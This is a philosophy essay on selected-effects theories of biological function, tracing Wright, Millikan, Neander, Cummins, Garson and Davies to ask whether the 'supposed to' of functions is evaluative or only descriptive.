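# Are the norms of selected functions evaluative or only descriptive?

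## Selected functions and four meanings of "supposed to"

In biology and engineering, the function of a thing is what it is for. Hearts are for pumping blood, kidneys for clearing waste from it, and can openers for opening cans. Unlike a list of effects, a statement of function helps explain why the thing exists or has the form it has. It also allows for failure, since a heart in cardiac arrest is still "supposed to" pump. Since the 1970s philosophers have disagreed about what could make such statements true of a heart, which nobody designed. There is a further question about what "supposed to" means here, because its ordinary uses range from stating a timetable (the train is supposed to leave at nine) to making a demand on a person (you are supposed to help her).

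One leading account of what makes function statements true is the selected-effects theory, also called the etiological theory. It holds that a thing's function is the effect for which selection favoured things of its type in the past. A human heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound. Animals whose hearts pumped well lived to breed, and their young inherited similar hearts. The thumping accompanied the pumping but did nothing to bring this about, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. A diseased heart that can no longer pump descends from the same ancestral hearts as a healthy one, so it still has the function of pumping, as the philosopher Ruth Millikan (1989) maintains in *In Defense of Proper Functions*. It malfunctions because it cannot perform that function.

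Every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped, so a list of which animals survived would not by itself separate the two effects. They differ in that pumping helped animals survive and thumping did not. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, gives the example of polar bears, whose warm coats are also heavy. The same bears have both properties, so warmth and weight go with exactly the same average success in breeding, but only the warmth kept bears alive. Buller uses the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction to say that there was selection *for* warm coats and merely selection *of* heavy ones. In the same way, there was selection for hearts that pump and merely selection of hearts that thump.

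A function in this sense is a historical property. The philosopher of biology Justin Garson compares it with being a sibling or an igneous rock, which also depends on a thing's history rather than its present state. A heart's history determines which function it has, while its present condition determines whether it can perform that function. An organ can therefore have a function that it is unable to carry out.

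### From Wright's formula to copied lineages

The theory grew out of a two-line formula by the American philosopher Larry Wright, whose 1973 article "Functions" changed the direction of the debate. Earlier writers, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel among them, had treated explanation as a kind of deduction. If its function explains the heart, then from the fact that vertebrates need their blood to circulate, together with some laws, one should be able to deduce that they have hearts. The deduction fails, because a mechanical pump would circulate the blood as well. Wright worked with a looser idea of explanation, on which it is enough to cite something that helps account for the presence of the thing. To say that the function of X is Z, he proposed, is to say that

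- X is there because it does Z, and
- Z results from X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump, and the pumping results from their being there. Thumping also results from the heart's being there, but no heart is there because it thumps. Wright's formula therefore separates functions from lucky benefits. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) repeats two earlier critics' point that thumping helps keep some people alive, because doctors listen to heart sounds when they make a diagnosis. The formula still counts this benefit as accidental.

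The weak spot in Wright's formula is the word "because". A heart can pump only once it exists, so it is unclear how its pumping could explain why it exists. The pumping of *earlier* hearts could explain this one, but Wright did not want his "because" reduced to a statement about the past. Millikan objected that he had not explained how a truth about the present could cause something else to be so at present. The formula also counts too many things as functions. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapts a counterexample from Christopher Boorse. A small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one, and the current would wash the small rock away if it did not. The small rock is there because it holds up the large rock, and the holding up results from its being there. By Wright's formula, then, holding up the large rock is the small rock's function, which hardly anyone would accept.

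Millikan's remedy for both problems is to tie functions to lineages of copies. Roughly, an item has what she calls the "proper function" F when it meets three conditions. It arose as a copy of earlier items, or as a copy of a copy. Those earlier items performed F, in part because of the properties that the copying passed on. And the item exists because they performed F, where "because" has its ordinary causal and historical sense. The heart meets these conditions by way of the genes that build it. The small rock does not, because it is not a copy of anything. The definition also avoids the circle in Wright's formula, since the ancestors' effects explain the descendant's existence.

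Millikan adds a second way to have a proper function, which applies to new things. If a device has the function of producing items that do a certain job, its products have "derived" proper functions even if nothing quite like them has existed before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) mentions antibodies to a newly met infection as the kind of case she had in mind. Between them, the two ways cover organs, instincts, learned behaviour, customs, words and tools, and Millikan applies her definition to all of these in the same sense.

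The insistence on copying has a price. As Godfrey-Smith observes, a state of the brain that an animal's own learning has recruited for a task may belong to no lineage at all, although Wright's simpler formula would have given it a function. (Garson has since argued for dropping the requirement.)

Karen Neander's *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991) defines proper function for biology only, and most later writers either build on its definition or criticize it. The proper function of an item in an organism is to do whatever earlier items of that type did that both contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and caused natural selection to select the genotype that the item expresses. Inclusive fitness is an organism's own success in reproducing together with its effect on the reproduction of its relatives. For example, a dog's heart has the function of pumping because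 the pumping of earlier hearts helped the dog's ancestors to leave descendants, and natural selection retained the genes for such hearts for that reason.

Neander's condition about the fitness of O's ancestors excludes some effects that the condition about selection alone would count as functions. An example comes from the segregation distorter, a fruit fly gene that Buller describes. It damages the sperm that carry the rival version of the gene. In a male with one copy of the distorter, 95 to 99 per cent of the working sperm carry it, so nearly all his offspring inherit it. A male with two copies is sterile or dies before he can breed. The damage to rival sperm explains why the gene persists. If a function were simply whatever effect explains persistence, this damage would be the gene's function, but biologists do not talk that way about a trait that works against the animal that has it.

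Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, prefers to keep such cases and relativise the functions. On his account, genes that spread at the organism's expense have functions relative to the gene itself, and oak galls have a function for the gall wasp, whose genes cause them, but not for the oak. On either approach, a selected function is usually a function for a particular beneficiary. But the function is tied to reproductive success, which may not coincide with the animal's own survival or health. Cummins mentions salmon species in which the sex organs, working exactly as they should, cause the fish to die.

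William Harvey described what the heart does for the body early in the seventeenth century and knew nothing of natural selection, so several critics concluded that selection could not be part of what "function" means. Millikan replied that she was offering a theoretical definition, not analysing what people mean by the word. Chemists define water as H2O in the same way, and people could recognise water long before they knew that. Neander defended conceptual analysis, but the concept she analysed was that of present-day biologists. On either view, the everyday connotations of "supposed to" are weak evidence about what a selected function involves. People may hear praise or command in the phrase, but it takes argument to establish whether selected functions involve either.

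The human appendix descends from organs that were once useful, so if selection at any point in the past could give a trait its function, the appendix would count as having a function that it has lost. Griffiths and Godfrey-Smith therefore count an effect as a function only if it helped to maintain the trait during recent selection, and they treat an organ as vestigial when its old effect no longer did so.

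Peter Schwartz, in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, points out a problem with this restriction to recent selection. Many traits with obvious functions may not have undergone recent selection, since selection needs variants to work on and a population may not have had any. Buller raises the same objection to requiring any selection, recent or ancient. He prefers a weaker theory, on which a trait has a function if it is hereditary and earlier instances contributed to their bearers' fitness, whether or not they ever competed with an alternative. The heart presumably has a function on all these versions, since mutation regularly produces worse hearts for selection to eliminate.

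### Functions without a history

The main rival conception of function does not depend on history. Cummins, writing two years after Wright's article, argued that scientists cite a part's function to explain how the larger system does something, not why the part is there. His model is an assembly line, which can produce a car because each station performs one simple task and the tasks are organised. A worker's function on the line is whatever he contributes to producing the car.

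A causal-role function is relative to an analysis of some capacity of a system. The function of x in a system s is to do F when x can do F in s and the analysis correctly explains the capacity of s partly by appeal to x's ability to do F. For example, the heart has the function of pumping relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste around the body.

Thumping is a harder case here than it was for Wright. The circulatory system has a capacity to make a throbbing noise, and the heart's beat explains the throb. Cummins did not rule the case out on principle. He argued that talk of functions is more worthwhile the simpler the parts' capacities are than the whole's, the more they differ in kind from it, and the more organisation it takes to get from one to the other. Explaining a noise by noisy parts meets all three criteria poorly. But the difference is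 one of degree, and it depends on which capacity is being explained. Griffiths notes that housing liver flukes (parasitic flatworms) is therefore a causal-role function of the liver, relative to the body's capacity to die of an infestation of them. A bit of dirt stuck in a pipe can likewise have the function of a one-way valve.

Cummins also thought the appeal to selection rested on a mistake about evolution. He argued that whether an organism has a certain structure depends on the genetic plan it inherits, and that mutation alters these plans regardless of what the structures do. Selection can remove bad plans but not create good ones. He concluded that the usefulness of hearts does not explain why a particular animal has one. Defenders of the selected-effects theory have mostly answered by changing what the function is meant to explain. For Griffiths, a trait's function is the component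 of fitness that one must cite to explain why any members of the population have the trait at all. Garson agrees and adds that the function supplies only part of that explanation.

The important difference for the meaning of "supposed to" is that Cummins's definition requires a thing to be capable of whatever it has the function of doing. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may be unable to circulate enough blood to sustain life. If so, the heart "simply lacks that function", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, and so is not failing at anything. Cummins did not consider it a flaw in a theory of functions that it provides no account of malfunction. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, arguing that a part can be called defective when it cannot do what other parts of its type do in such systems. He still accepts both conceptions, using Wright's to explain why a part is there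 and Cummins's to explain how the system works.

### Four claims in one phrase

Suppose that the selected-effects theory is right about the heart, and that the damaged heart on the surgeon's table is still supposed to pump. Someone who says this heart is "supposed to" pump could be making any of four claims.

1. *There is a standard of performance.* Some measure applies to the heart which it can meet or miss, and the measure goes on applying to it when it misses.
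2. *The heart can be good of its kind.* What hearts do, or are for, ranks them as better and worse hearts, and one that pumps well is to that extent a good heart.
3. *Pumping is good for something.* There is some being that is better off because the heart pumps than it would otherwise be.
4. *There is a reason-giving norm.* The fact that the heart is supposed to pump gives some agent, by itself, a reason to see that it pumps.

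Even the claim about a standard goes beyond description. Neither a stone nor a heart in cardiac arrest pumps blood, but only the heart fails to meet a standard. When Garson calls functions "normative", he means only that a trait can fail to perform its function. A claim is only about a standard unless it implies, without further premises, that a thing that meets the standard is a better thing of its kind than one that doesn't.

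Something can fall outside a norm without being worse for it, as statistical norms show. Most adults at rest have a pulse of between 60 and 100 beats a minute, but an endurance athlete's heart may beat only 45 times. The normal range still applies to that heart, yet no cardiologist would infer from the figure alone that it is worse than the average one. So some norms are not evaluative. This does not show that functional norms are among them, because functional norms are not statistical. As Millikan points out, the typical mating display may well attract no mate, even though attracting a mate is its function.

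A thing can be good of its kind, as a good knife cuts and a good watch keeps time. Millikan borrows a joke from the Winnie-the-Pooh books to show the difference between belonging to a functional kind and being good of that kind. Christopher Robin has made a brake for a train and says that it is a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet. We can accept that it is a brake, since a thing can belong to a functional kind without ever having done its job. But to be a good brake, it has to be able to do that job.

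We can tell this sort of goodness from benefit by asking whom the thing is good for. Anyone who says that a thing is beneficial must be able to name a being whose life goes better because of it. ("Good for" can also state a use, as when a knife is good for cutting, but that sense belongs with goodness of a kind.) Calling a thing a good one of its kind doesn't require naming anyone who benefits. A thumbscrew, for example, is a small vice for crushing fingers, and a good one turns smoothly, holds its pressure and does not break. Its being a good one doesn't benefit the victim or, on the face of it, the thumbscrew. The torturer may get the confession he wants, but that confession could ruin him, and the thumbscrew would have been just as good.

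The dog is the obvious beneficiary of its heart's pumping. But the claim that pumping is good for something could mean that it is good for the dog or that it is good for the dog's heart, and these are quite different views. The second is not absurd on its face, since the heart's own muscle needs oxygen from the blood it pumps. Only a benefit to the thing that has the function would give that thing what philosophers call a good of its own. Showing that pumping raises fitness is not enough to establish a benefit, because fitness measures reproductive success, and a salmon that dies after spawning can have high fitness.

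To test whether a norm gives a reason to act or only concerns benefit, we can imagine someone who knows all the facts about the function and whom it benefits, but has no relevant desire, has made no promise, holds no post that would oblige her to act, and has not yet accepted any general duty to help. If she makes a mistake by giving those facts no weight in deciding what to do, the norm gives reasons by itself. If we must first add that she is the animal's vet, or that everyone ought to relieve suffering, the reason comes at least partly from that addition.

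A liver fluke uses suckers to fasten itself inside a sheep. If a fluke can be better or worse off, which some would deny, then holding on is good for it. It does not seem to follow that anybody has a reason to help the suckers hold, and a farmer has good reason to dislodge them. Some moral philosophers think that the good of every living thing counts for something, and they will reply that there is a reason to help the fluke, but that the sheep's interests outweigh it. They may be right, but their reply relies on an ethical premise that the natural history of suckers does not establish. That premise could be false even if holding on benefits the fluke.

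Each claim, then, can hold while the next one fails, and a later claim can sometimes hold without an earlier one. For example, heart sounds are good for a patient whose doctor hears a murmur in time, but selection has set no standard of loudness for hearts, so a heart too quiet for the stethoscope has not failed at anything. An argument that pumping is good for the dog may therefore not depend at all on the history that makes pumping the heart's function, and we have to check in each case where the value comes from.

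### What depends on the answer

Many philosophical uses of selected functions require only a standard. Many accounts of disease hold that a disease involves some part of the body or mind failing in its function. Garson gives the example of ADHD. On the selected-effects theory, whether ADHD is a dysfunction or just a different way for a mind to work depends on how it evolved, not on what a society finds convenient. Theories of mental representation similarly use functions to explain how a brain state can be about something and can also misrepresent it.

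An evaluative element would be unwelcome for these purposes. Garson holds that whether a thing has a function does not depend on anyone's values or goals, and that if it did, this would threaten the theory's claim to describe functions as part of the natural world. His worry concerns only values that depend on someone holding them. A philosopher who believes that some things are in fact good or bad for organisms need not share this worry. So accepting the stronger readings of "supposed to" has consequences for the theory, and its supporters cannot treat the choice as a matter of taste.

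The claim about benefit differs from the other three in its consequences. A selected function gives the thing that has it a good of its own, and so makes it something that others could benefit or wrong for its own sake, only if performing the function is good for that thing. Someone who bends the blade of a can opener damages it and may harm the person who was going to use it, but harms the can opener itself only if it can be well or badly off. The bent opener misses its standard of performance and has become a bad can opener, but neither fact settles whether anything bad has happened *to it*. Reasons to act do not settle this either, since a curator has reasons to keep a painting out of the sun that do not depend on the painting's having a welfare. On Millikan's definition, hearts, screwdrivers and words all have proper functions in the same sense. Anyone who thinks that a proper function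 is enough to give the heart a good of its own will have to explain why the same argument does not apply to the screwdriver.

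## What Millikan and Neander claimed

Millikan and Neander both called functions "normative", and Neander once called the standard that a function sets "evaluative". But neither argued that having a function gives a heart, let alone a screwdriver, a good of its own. Later writers have relied on both words, so it matters how much each author meant by them.

### Millikan's "proper" and "supposed to"

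Millikan coined the term "proper function". In *Biofunctions* (2002), she explains that she meant "proper" in the sense of the Latin *proprius*, "one's own", which is also the root of "property". A thing's proper function is the one that belongs to it, not just anything it happens to do. She grants that the everyday phrase "functioning properly" leans towards an evaluative meaning, which may be why some readers have taken her term to be evaluative.

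She treated "supposed to" in the same way. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), which set out her theory, she sometimes wrote that things are supposed to perform their functions. But she defined the phrase in naturalistic terms, using only the sort of facts that natural science deals with, and listed it in the book's glossary of technical terms. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in the *Introduction* to a volume of essays on her work, recount that Cummins asked what it could mean for an object to be supposed to do something if nobody had made it for that purpose. They think Millikan's account meets this challenge. On her account, the heart is supposed to pump because earlier hearts pumped and this one exists as a result. Someone who uses the phrase in that sense has not yet claimed that pumping is good.

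Millikan says that proper function is a normative notion, but she denies that normative terms are always evaluative. They can indicate any measure that actual cases can depart from. A numerical average is a norm in this sense, and so is a regularity, as when someone looks at the western sky and says it ought to be sunny tomorrow. If it rains, the weather has departed from the regularity, but that departure doesn't make it worse weather.

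Like the athlete's slow pulse, these examples show only that some norms are not evaluative. To place proper functions among them, Millikan relies on her definition, which she states in terms of copying, past performance and causes, without reference to value. If "proper function" is only her technical term, the definition is enough to show that its norms are not evaluative. But she also thinks it can serve as a theoretical definition of purpose. If having a purpose involves something good, as supporters of value-laden teleology believe, then a definition that leaves out goodness is incomplete. So her remark about the word "normative" does not refute those philosophers, and answering them requires a separate argument.

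Functions also differ from averages and regularities in that a thing can fail at its function. A heart that cannot pump has failed at something, whereas a man who is taller than average has not failed at being of average height. Millikan accepts this. Proper functions, she writes, "define a standard of their own kind", and a thing departs from that standard when its purpose goes unfulfilled. Sometimes the thing itself is malformed. A deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing, and a word mispronounced so badly that nobody understands it can still have the functions of the word the speaker was copying. In other cases the thing is normal, but the conditions its ancestors relied on are missing. Honeybees dance to direct other workers to nectar, and a perfect dance fails to do this if the hive has no healthy workers left to follow it.

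In her 1989 paper, Millikan asks why a defective thing falls under a standard at all. She distinguishes being defective from being a borderline case. A monograph may be a borderline case of a book, but it is not a defective book. A can opener that has never opened a can may still be a clear case of a can opener. Resemblance does not explain why the standard applies, since a piece of driftwood can look just like an oar without being one, and so without being a bad one.

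Her own explanation appeals to history, and she accepts an odd consequence of it. If a cosmic accident produced a molecule-for-molecule double of you, its heart would pump as yours does but would not have the function of pumping, because it would not be a copy of anything. No part of the double could be defective, and she writes that the double "falls under no norms". If its heart stopped, that might still be bad for the double, as many people will feel, but the badness would not consist in missing a standard of the kind Millikan defined.

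Millikan originally wanted such a standard to explain purpose and intentionality, which is the way that thoughts and sentences are *about* things. Purposes can go unfulfilled and beliefs can be false, and she thought that the same pattern lay behind both. In *Biofunctions* she writes that capturing normativity in general was certainly not the point. She was not trying to explain goodness or tell people what to do. Most linguists and philosophers of language assume that prescriptive rules govern a language. *Language: A Biological Model* (Millikan 2005) instead compares the partial regularities of language to the biological norms that natural selection produces.

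### Neander's "evaluative standard"

Neander's wording changed more over the years than Millikan's. In her 1991 article, she argued that biology requires a normative notion of proper function, and that this notion must take history into account. She was analysing the concept that biologists use, so her claim is about what biologists need to be able to say, for instance that a kidney is not working as it should. This does not seem to commit them to approving of what kidneys do.

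Eight years later, Neander (1999) used a stronger word in *Fitness and the Fate of Unicorns*. She wrote that anyone who ascribes a natural function to a thing thereby applies to it "an evaluative standard" that it might fail to meet "even chronically". A thing fails chronically if it fails consistently, even in ideal circumstances, as an eye that has been blind since birth does.

Burelli (2019), in *Norms from Nature*, quotes this sentence and argues that if Millikan and Neander are right, functions supply standards of good and bad performance that do not depend on anyone's intentions or descriptions. On his view, an eye that sees well is a good eye even if nobody is there to say so. In the quoted sentence, Neander says only that there is a standard a thing can fail to meet. Burelli adds that a thing counts as good when it performs its function well. This extra step may be correct, but it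 needs its own argument, and Millikan had explicitly declined to call proper functions evaluative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004; current version by Peter Schulte and Neander, 2022) has the most cautious wording, describing functional norms as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Joe's pineal gland, for example, may have the function of secreting melatonin even though damage prevents it from secreting any. According to the entry, people in this field who call functions normative usually mean only that such malfunctions are possible. Some philosophers prefer to call a statement normative only if it entails, without further premises, that something ought to be so. The entry suggests that defenders of teleological theories may all agree that function statements are not normative in that sense.

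This passage may not give the final view of Neander, who died in 2020, because it mainly reports what defenders of such theories have in common. Still, it raises the question of whether a standard can be both evaluative, as she wrote in 1999, and merely descriptive.

The norms of selected functions can be evaluative if "evaluative" means only that we can use them as standards to evaluate things. Kennel clubs publish breed standards, and the one for pugs includes a flat face. A judge at a dog show can rank pugs by this standard. A vet may agree with the whole ranking and still think the standard is bad, because flat-faced dogs often have trouble breathing. The ranking does not imply that the winner is better off than the other pugs or that anyone should breed more dogs like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "evaluate" in this weak sense when it says that we evaluate beliefs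 as true or false.

If that is what Neander meant, her statements are consistent, and her disagreement with Millikan is about a word. Her stress on chronic failure supports this reading, because it concerns the possibility of malfunction, not the value of success. But she may have meant that meeting the standard makes a thing good of its kind. She would then have claimed more in 1999 than the encyclopedia entry does, although the two would not strictly contradict each other. The entry denies that a function statement entails an ought, and someone who says "this is a good heart" is not obviously saying that anyone ought to do anything.

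### What Garson keeps

Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, avoids the ambiguity by using "normative" to imply only that malfunction is possible. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute the word's meaning and calls his own use "fairly deflationary". His definition is narrower than Millikan's account of norms in general, since things can depart from an average without malfunctioning.

Garson follows Neander in distinguishing proper functions from "function" in a minimal sense, the one we use when we contrast an organ's form with its function. In the minimal sense, the function of a kneecap is whatever activity its structure makes possible, such as extending the knee. If an accident crushes the kneecap, it no longer supports that activity, but this change is not a malfunction in the minimal sense. We need the notion of a proper function to say that the kneecap has failed. Garson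 argues that much of biomedicine would be incoherent without this notion, because one of the main tasks of biomedicine is to document how parts of the body fail to do what they are supposed to do.

Garson's definition of malfunction doesn't require anyone to approve of the function. He mentions a conjecture by some evolutionary theorists that psychopathy, or some part of it such as a lack of empathy, has a selective advantage as long as it is very rare. If they are right, the lack of empathy may have a function, and a psychopath who began to feel sorry for his victims might be malfunctioning in Garson's sense. Most of us would welcome that change, and Garson's definition gives us no reason to regret it.

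### How a brain state can be wrong

The theories of mind that Millikan and Neander were working on need a standard of this sort. They try to explain in naturalistic terms what makes a brain state about one thing and not another. According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the crude causal theory, a state represents cats if and only if cats, and nothing else, always cause it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and mistakenly believes that there is a cat in front of her. A fox has caused the state that cats usually cause, so according to the crude theory the state must mean something like "a cat or a small fox is present", which is true. The theory therefore turns every mistake into a correct belief about a wider class of things.

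The philosopher Fred Dretske used functions to explain how misrepresentation is possible. He began with a relation he called indicating. A state indicates that a cat is present only if a cat is present, so it cannot indicate falsely. But a state can have the *function* of indicating cats and fail to perform it, as Joan's belief may on this occasion. On this approach, misrepresentation is possible for much the same reason that a damaged heart can still have the function of pumping.

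Millikan also explains error by functions, but she appeals to what a representation helps its users do. Ryder and colleagues illustrate her view with beavers, which slap their tails on the water to signal danger. The slap has the function of getting other beavers to safety. Slaps did this in the past because danger was present often enough when a beaver slapped, so a slap represents danger. Fleeing beavers also needed oxygen, but the slap does not represent oxygen, because its time and place vary with those of danger and not with anything about the air. A slap when there is no danger therefore represents danger falsely.

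False representations need not come from broken mechanisms, though. A beaver with excellent hearing may slap its tail at the sound of a harmless falling branch. A belief can also be true even though something went wrong in forming it. In one of Millikan's examples, which Ryder and colleagues relate, somebody concludes from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Daniel Dennett is in the next room, and by luck he is. Misrepresentation is like malfunction because both are failures to meet a standard fixed by history, but either can occur without the other.

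Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, applies the same idea to rules. She takes up a puzzle from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein about what makes it the case that I mean addition by "plus". Kripke invents a rival operation, "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are smaller than 57 and otherwise gives 5. If I have never added a number as large as 57, all my past answers fit both rules. Yet the right answer to "68 plus 57" is 125 if I mean addition and 5 if I mean quus. My dispositions do not settle which I mean, because I am disposed to make mistakes in arithmetic, and to count them as mistakes we need a standard from which my dispositions can diverge.

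Millikan proposes that to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it, and that to go wrong is to fail in that purpose. The purpose cannot always be a sentence or picture in the mind, because interpreting the sentence or picture would require another rule, and so on without end. So there must be purposes that nobody represents, and she argues that these are biological purposes of the kind hearts have.

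Millikan's example is the male hoverfly, which waits in the air and darts off to intercept passing females. She takes the details from the biologists Collett and Land. To intercept a female, the male must turn through an angle equal to the position of her image on his retina, minus a tenth of the image's speed in degrees per second, plus or minus 180 degrees. If her image is at the centre of his retina and moving at 500 degrees per second, he must turn 0 − 50 + 180, or 130 degrees. The fly probably doesn't work this out from an inner statement of the rule. But he has a mechanism that spread partly because it made earlier males conform to the rule, and so brought them together with females. If he turns 100 degrees instead, he has made an error, even if a fault in his nerves disposes him to make the same turn every time.

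Males also chase pebbles and distant birds. A male that turns after a pebble at exactly the prescribed angle has followed the rule correctly, although he will not find a mate. On this account, which turn is correct does not depend on whether following the rule is good for him, even though his darting makes him conspicuous and may attract predators.

A theory of content therefore needs a standard that a state can fail to meet, and adding that it is good to meet the standard would explain nothing more. Some kinds of value would undermine the explanation. If what counts as a function depended on someone's goals, using functions to explain what goals are about would be circular. A prescriptive norm would also raise the problem of deriving an ought from an is.

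Some philosophers object even to this much normativity. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue that any norm essential to mental content would have to guide the thinker's performance. But a thinker must already have thoughts with content to follow a norm on purpose, which threatens a vicious regress. Jarvis, in *Norms of Intentionality*, replies that norms can apply to a thing without guiding anyone. He imagines that Joe draws a map of Eugene, Oregon, from memory, while José, a city planner, draws a plan for redeveloping it. By coincidence, the two drawings are identical, molecule for molecule, and differ from the city in exactly the places José proposes to change. Joe's map is wrong in those places because it is supposed to match the city. José's plan is not wrong there, because the city is supposed to be changed to match it. Different norms therefore apply to the two drawings, although neither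 drawing can follow a rule.

The reply works against the regress if the norms of thought are like those of maps. If they are rules that a thinker must follow deliberately, the objection still holds. Jarvis insists that these norms are genuinely normative, and he writes that a map *ought*, in some sense, to match its city. But Joe's drawing and José's differ in the standard that applies to each, and we can understand that difference without settling how strong an "ought" it involves.

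### Whether the word matters

A critic may still object that the norms of functions should not be called norms if they neither make anything good nor tell anybody what to do. Earlier hearts did something that this heart cannot do, and calling the difference "normative" seems to add no further fact. Millikan's definition strengthens the objection because it is so broad that even an average counts as a norm, and showing that functions are normative in that sense is not much of a discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry acknowledges that it is unclear what genuine normativity requires, and so unclear whether functions have it.

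The best reply is to concede the word "norm" to the critic. The usage is not eccentric, since people already speak of statistical norms without meaning to praise or command anything, but nothing important depends on it. Instead of saying that the heart is subject to a norm, we can say that it has the function of pumping, cannot pump, and is therefore malfunctioning. A doctor can still tell a diseased heart from a healthy one, and Joan can still be wrong about the fox. But if defenders of the theory say that "normative" means only that malfunction is possible, they cannot later use the same word to show that a working heart is good or that somebody should repair a broken one.

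Giving up the word does not resolve the problem with "malfunction", which the new description still uses. The crushed kneecap could be described as merely changed, and so could the heart that cannot pump. Selected-effects theorists hold that the heart's history makes its inability to pump a failure, but critics such as Paul Sheldon Davies deny that any history of selection can do that.

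## Whether a history of selection can set a standard

In *Norms of Nature* (2001), Davies argues that organs have functions only in roughly Cummins's sense, and that no organ is supposed to do anything. Selected-effects theorists usually count their account of malfunction as an advantage over Cummins, but Davies denies that they have this advantage because, by their own definitions, a heart that cannot pump does not have the function of pumping.

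### Which hearts belong to the type

In outline, as Parsons sets it out in a review of *Norms of Nature*, the argument is this:

1. A thing can malfunction only if it has a function.
2. A heart has a selected function only as a member of a type that selection favoured.
3. What marks off such a type is the capacity that selection favoured, which for hearts is pumping.
4. So a heart that cannot pump does not belong to the type.
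5. It therefore has no selected function and cannot malfunction.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that pumping defines the type. Peppered moths illustrate Davies's reason for this claim. On the usual account, factory soot darkened the tree trunks around Manchester in the nineteenth century, and birds then caught more of the pale moths than of the dark ones. Dark wings spread because they hid the moths that had them. If the function of hiding moths on sooty bark belonged to wing colour in general, every pale moth would have malfunctioning wings, but pale wings are just the variety that was selected against. So the function must belong only to dark wings.

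Davies treats hearts in the same way. The hearts that helped our ancestors to survive were the ones that pumped. When a selected-effects theorist says that hearts exist because hearts pumped, the word "hearts" has to refer to the same things both times, or the statement relies on an ambiguity. The type with the function of pumping therefore contains only hearts that can pump. Like the pale wing, a heart that cannot pump belongs to the wider group but not to the group that has the function.

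Parsons finds it plausible that pumping distinguishes hearts as a type, but he doubts that every heart must therefore be able to pump. Many hearts must have helped their owners to survive by pumping, or the type would not exist, but it hardly follows that all of them did. Similarly, we identify migratory species by their migration, but a swallow that stays behind with a broken wing still belongs to one. Maarten Franssen makes the related point that selection can favour a type for what its members did on average, even if some of them did nothing useful.

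These replies do not explain what makes something a heart if the ability to pump does not. Without some other criterion, a selected-effects theorist has no grounds for calling one motionless lump of tissue a failed heart and another a tumour.

### A heart that never beat

Ema Sullivan-Bissett has proposed two conditions that would fill the gap. On her account, a thing belongs to a functional kind, and has the function of doing F, if and only if

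- it has one of a certain range of physical structures, and
- it stands in the right line of descent from at least one earlier thing that had a structure in that range, had some property that enabled it to do F, and owed its success under selection to doing F.

She suggests setting the range by how genes build the organ. A structure falls within it if the activity of the genes was close enough to the ancestral pattern to count as a reasonable attempt at such an organ. Her example is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which mutations in a single gene, TBX5, cause deformities of the arms or hands and defects of the heart, most commonly a hole in the wall between its left and right sides. Such a heart pumps less effectively, but it developed mostly as usual, so it counts as a malfunctioning heart. A shapeless lump that grew where a heart should be would fall outside the range.

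Neither a historical connection to ancestral hearts nor the right structure is enough alone. A person's lungs have the historical connection, because the same ancestors had lungs and hearts, but they have the wrong structure. The heart of the accidental double that Millikan imagined has the right structure but no ancestors.

An embryo may have a mutation that disables a protein its heart muscle needs to contract. The heart forms in the usual place, with chambers and valves, but it never beats. By Davies's argument, it has no selected function because it never had the capacity that selection favoured, so it isn't malfunctioning. But it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping, and one faulty protein probably leaves its structure within the range that Sullivan-Bissett's conditions allow. If so, those conditions give it the function of pumping, and it has malfunctioned from the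 start.

That verdict depends on how wide the range is, and "reasonable attempt" sounds like a standard itself. Sullivan-Bissett says that the phrase is a metaphor, that the width depends on which physical features selection acted on, and that nobody can settle this in advance. Biologists can often recognise a part by its position and descent even when it does nothing, which is a reply to a critic who may suspect that we judge a structure to be near enough only because we already know what a heart is meant to be like. Brandon (2001), in another review of *Norms of Nature*, mentions cave-dwelling animals that have things in the right place to have been eyes. If we can identify an eye in an animal that has never seen, we can identify a heart that has never beaten, though there will be borderline cases.

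Sullivan-Bissett also thinks that Davies's argument covers fewer cases than he supposes. Suppose a man's heart beats for sixty years and then stops. It once had the capacity to pump, so it belonged even to Davies's narrow type, and nothing in the selected-effects definitions requires a member to keep that capacity. Davies holds that the heart stops belonging to the type when it can no longer pump, but she finds no argument for this in his work. She does not rely on this reply alone, because it does not cover defects present from birth. These are among the clearest malfunctions, and a theory that left them out would be a poor one.

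Even if Davies is right about defective hearts, selected functions can still go unfulfilled. A healthy sperm has the capacity that selection favoured, so it belongs to the narrowest type and has the function of fertilising an egg, though it will almost certainly never meet one. Some standard would therefore still apply to healthy cells and organs in the wrong circumstances, but never to defective ones. That may explain how a beaver with excellent hearing can give a false alarm, but it is not enough for medicine, which mostly deals with defective parts.

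### How the past could set a norm

Davies has another objection, which would stand even if the heart that never beat did belong with the hearts that pumped. He asks how a history of selection could produce a norm in a present heart. Nothing about how pumping hearts spread looks like making a rule. As Brandon puts it, people can create expectations but a history of selection cannot. Davies (2014), reviewing the collection *Functions: Selection and Mechanisms*, writes that norms of performance are plausible only if we postulate abstract "offices" or "roles" that do not cause anything. A president who neglects the job is still failing at it because people set up the office with its duties, but nobody set up such an office for hearts.

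Parsons replies that the question rests on a mistake. Davies himself takes selected-effects theorists to hold that having a function is the same thing as having a certain kind of history. If so, it makes no sense to ask how the history produces the function. Similarly, being a widow just consists in having had a husband who died. A woman whose husband dies in a shipwreck hundreds of miles away becomes a widow at that moment, and it would be silly to look for a process by which the shipwreck makes her one.

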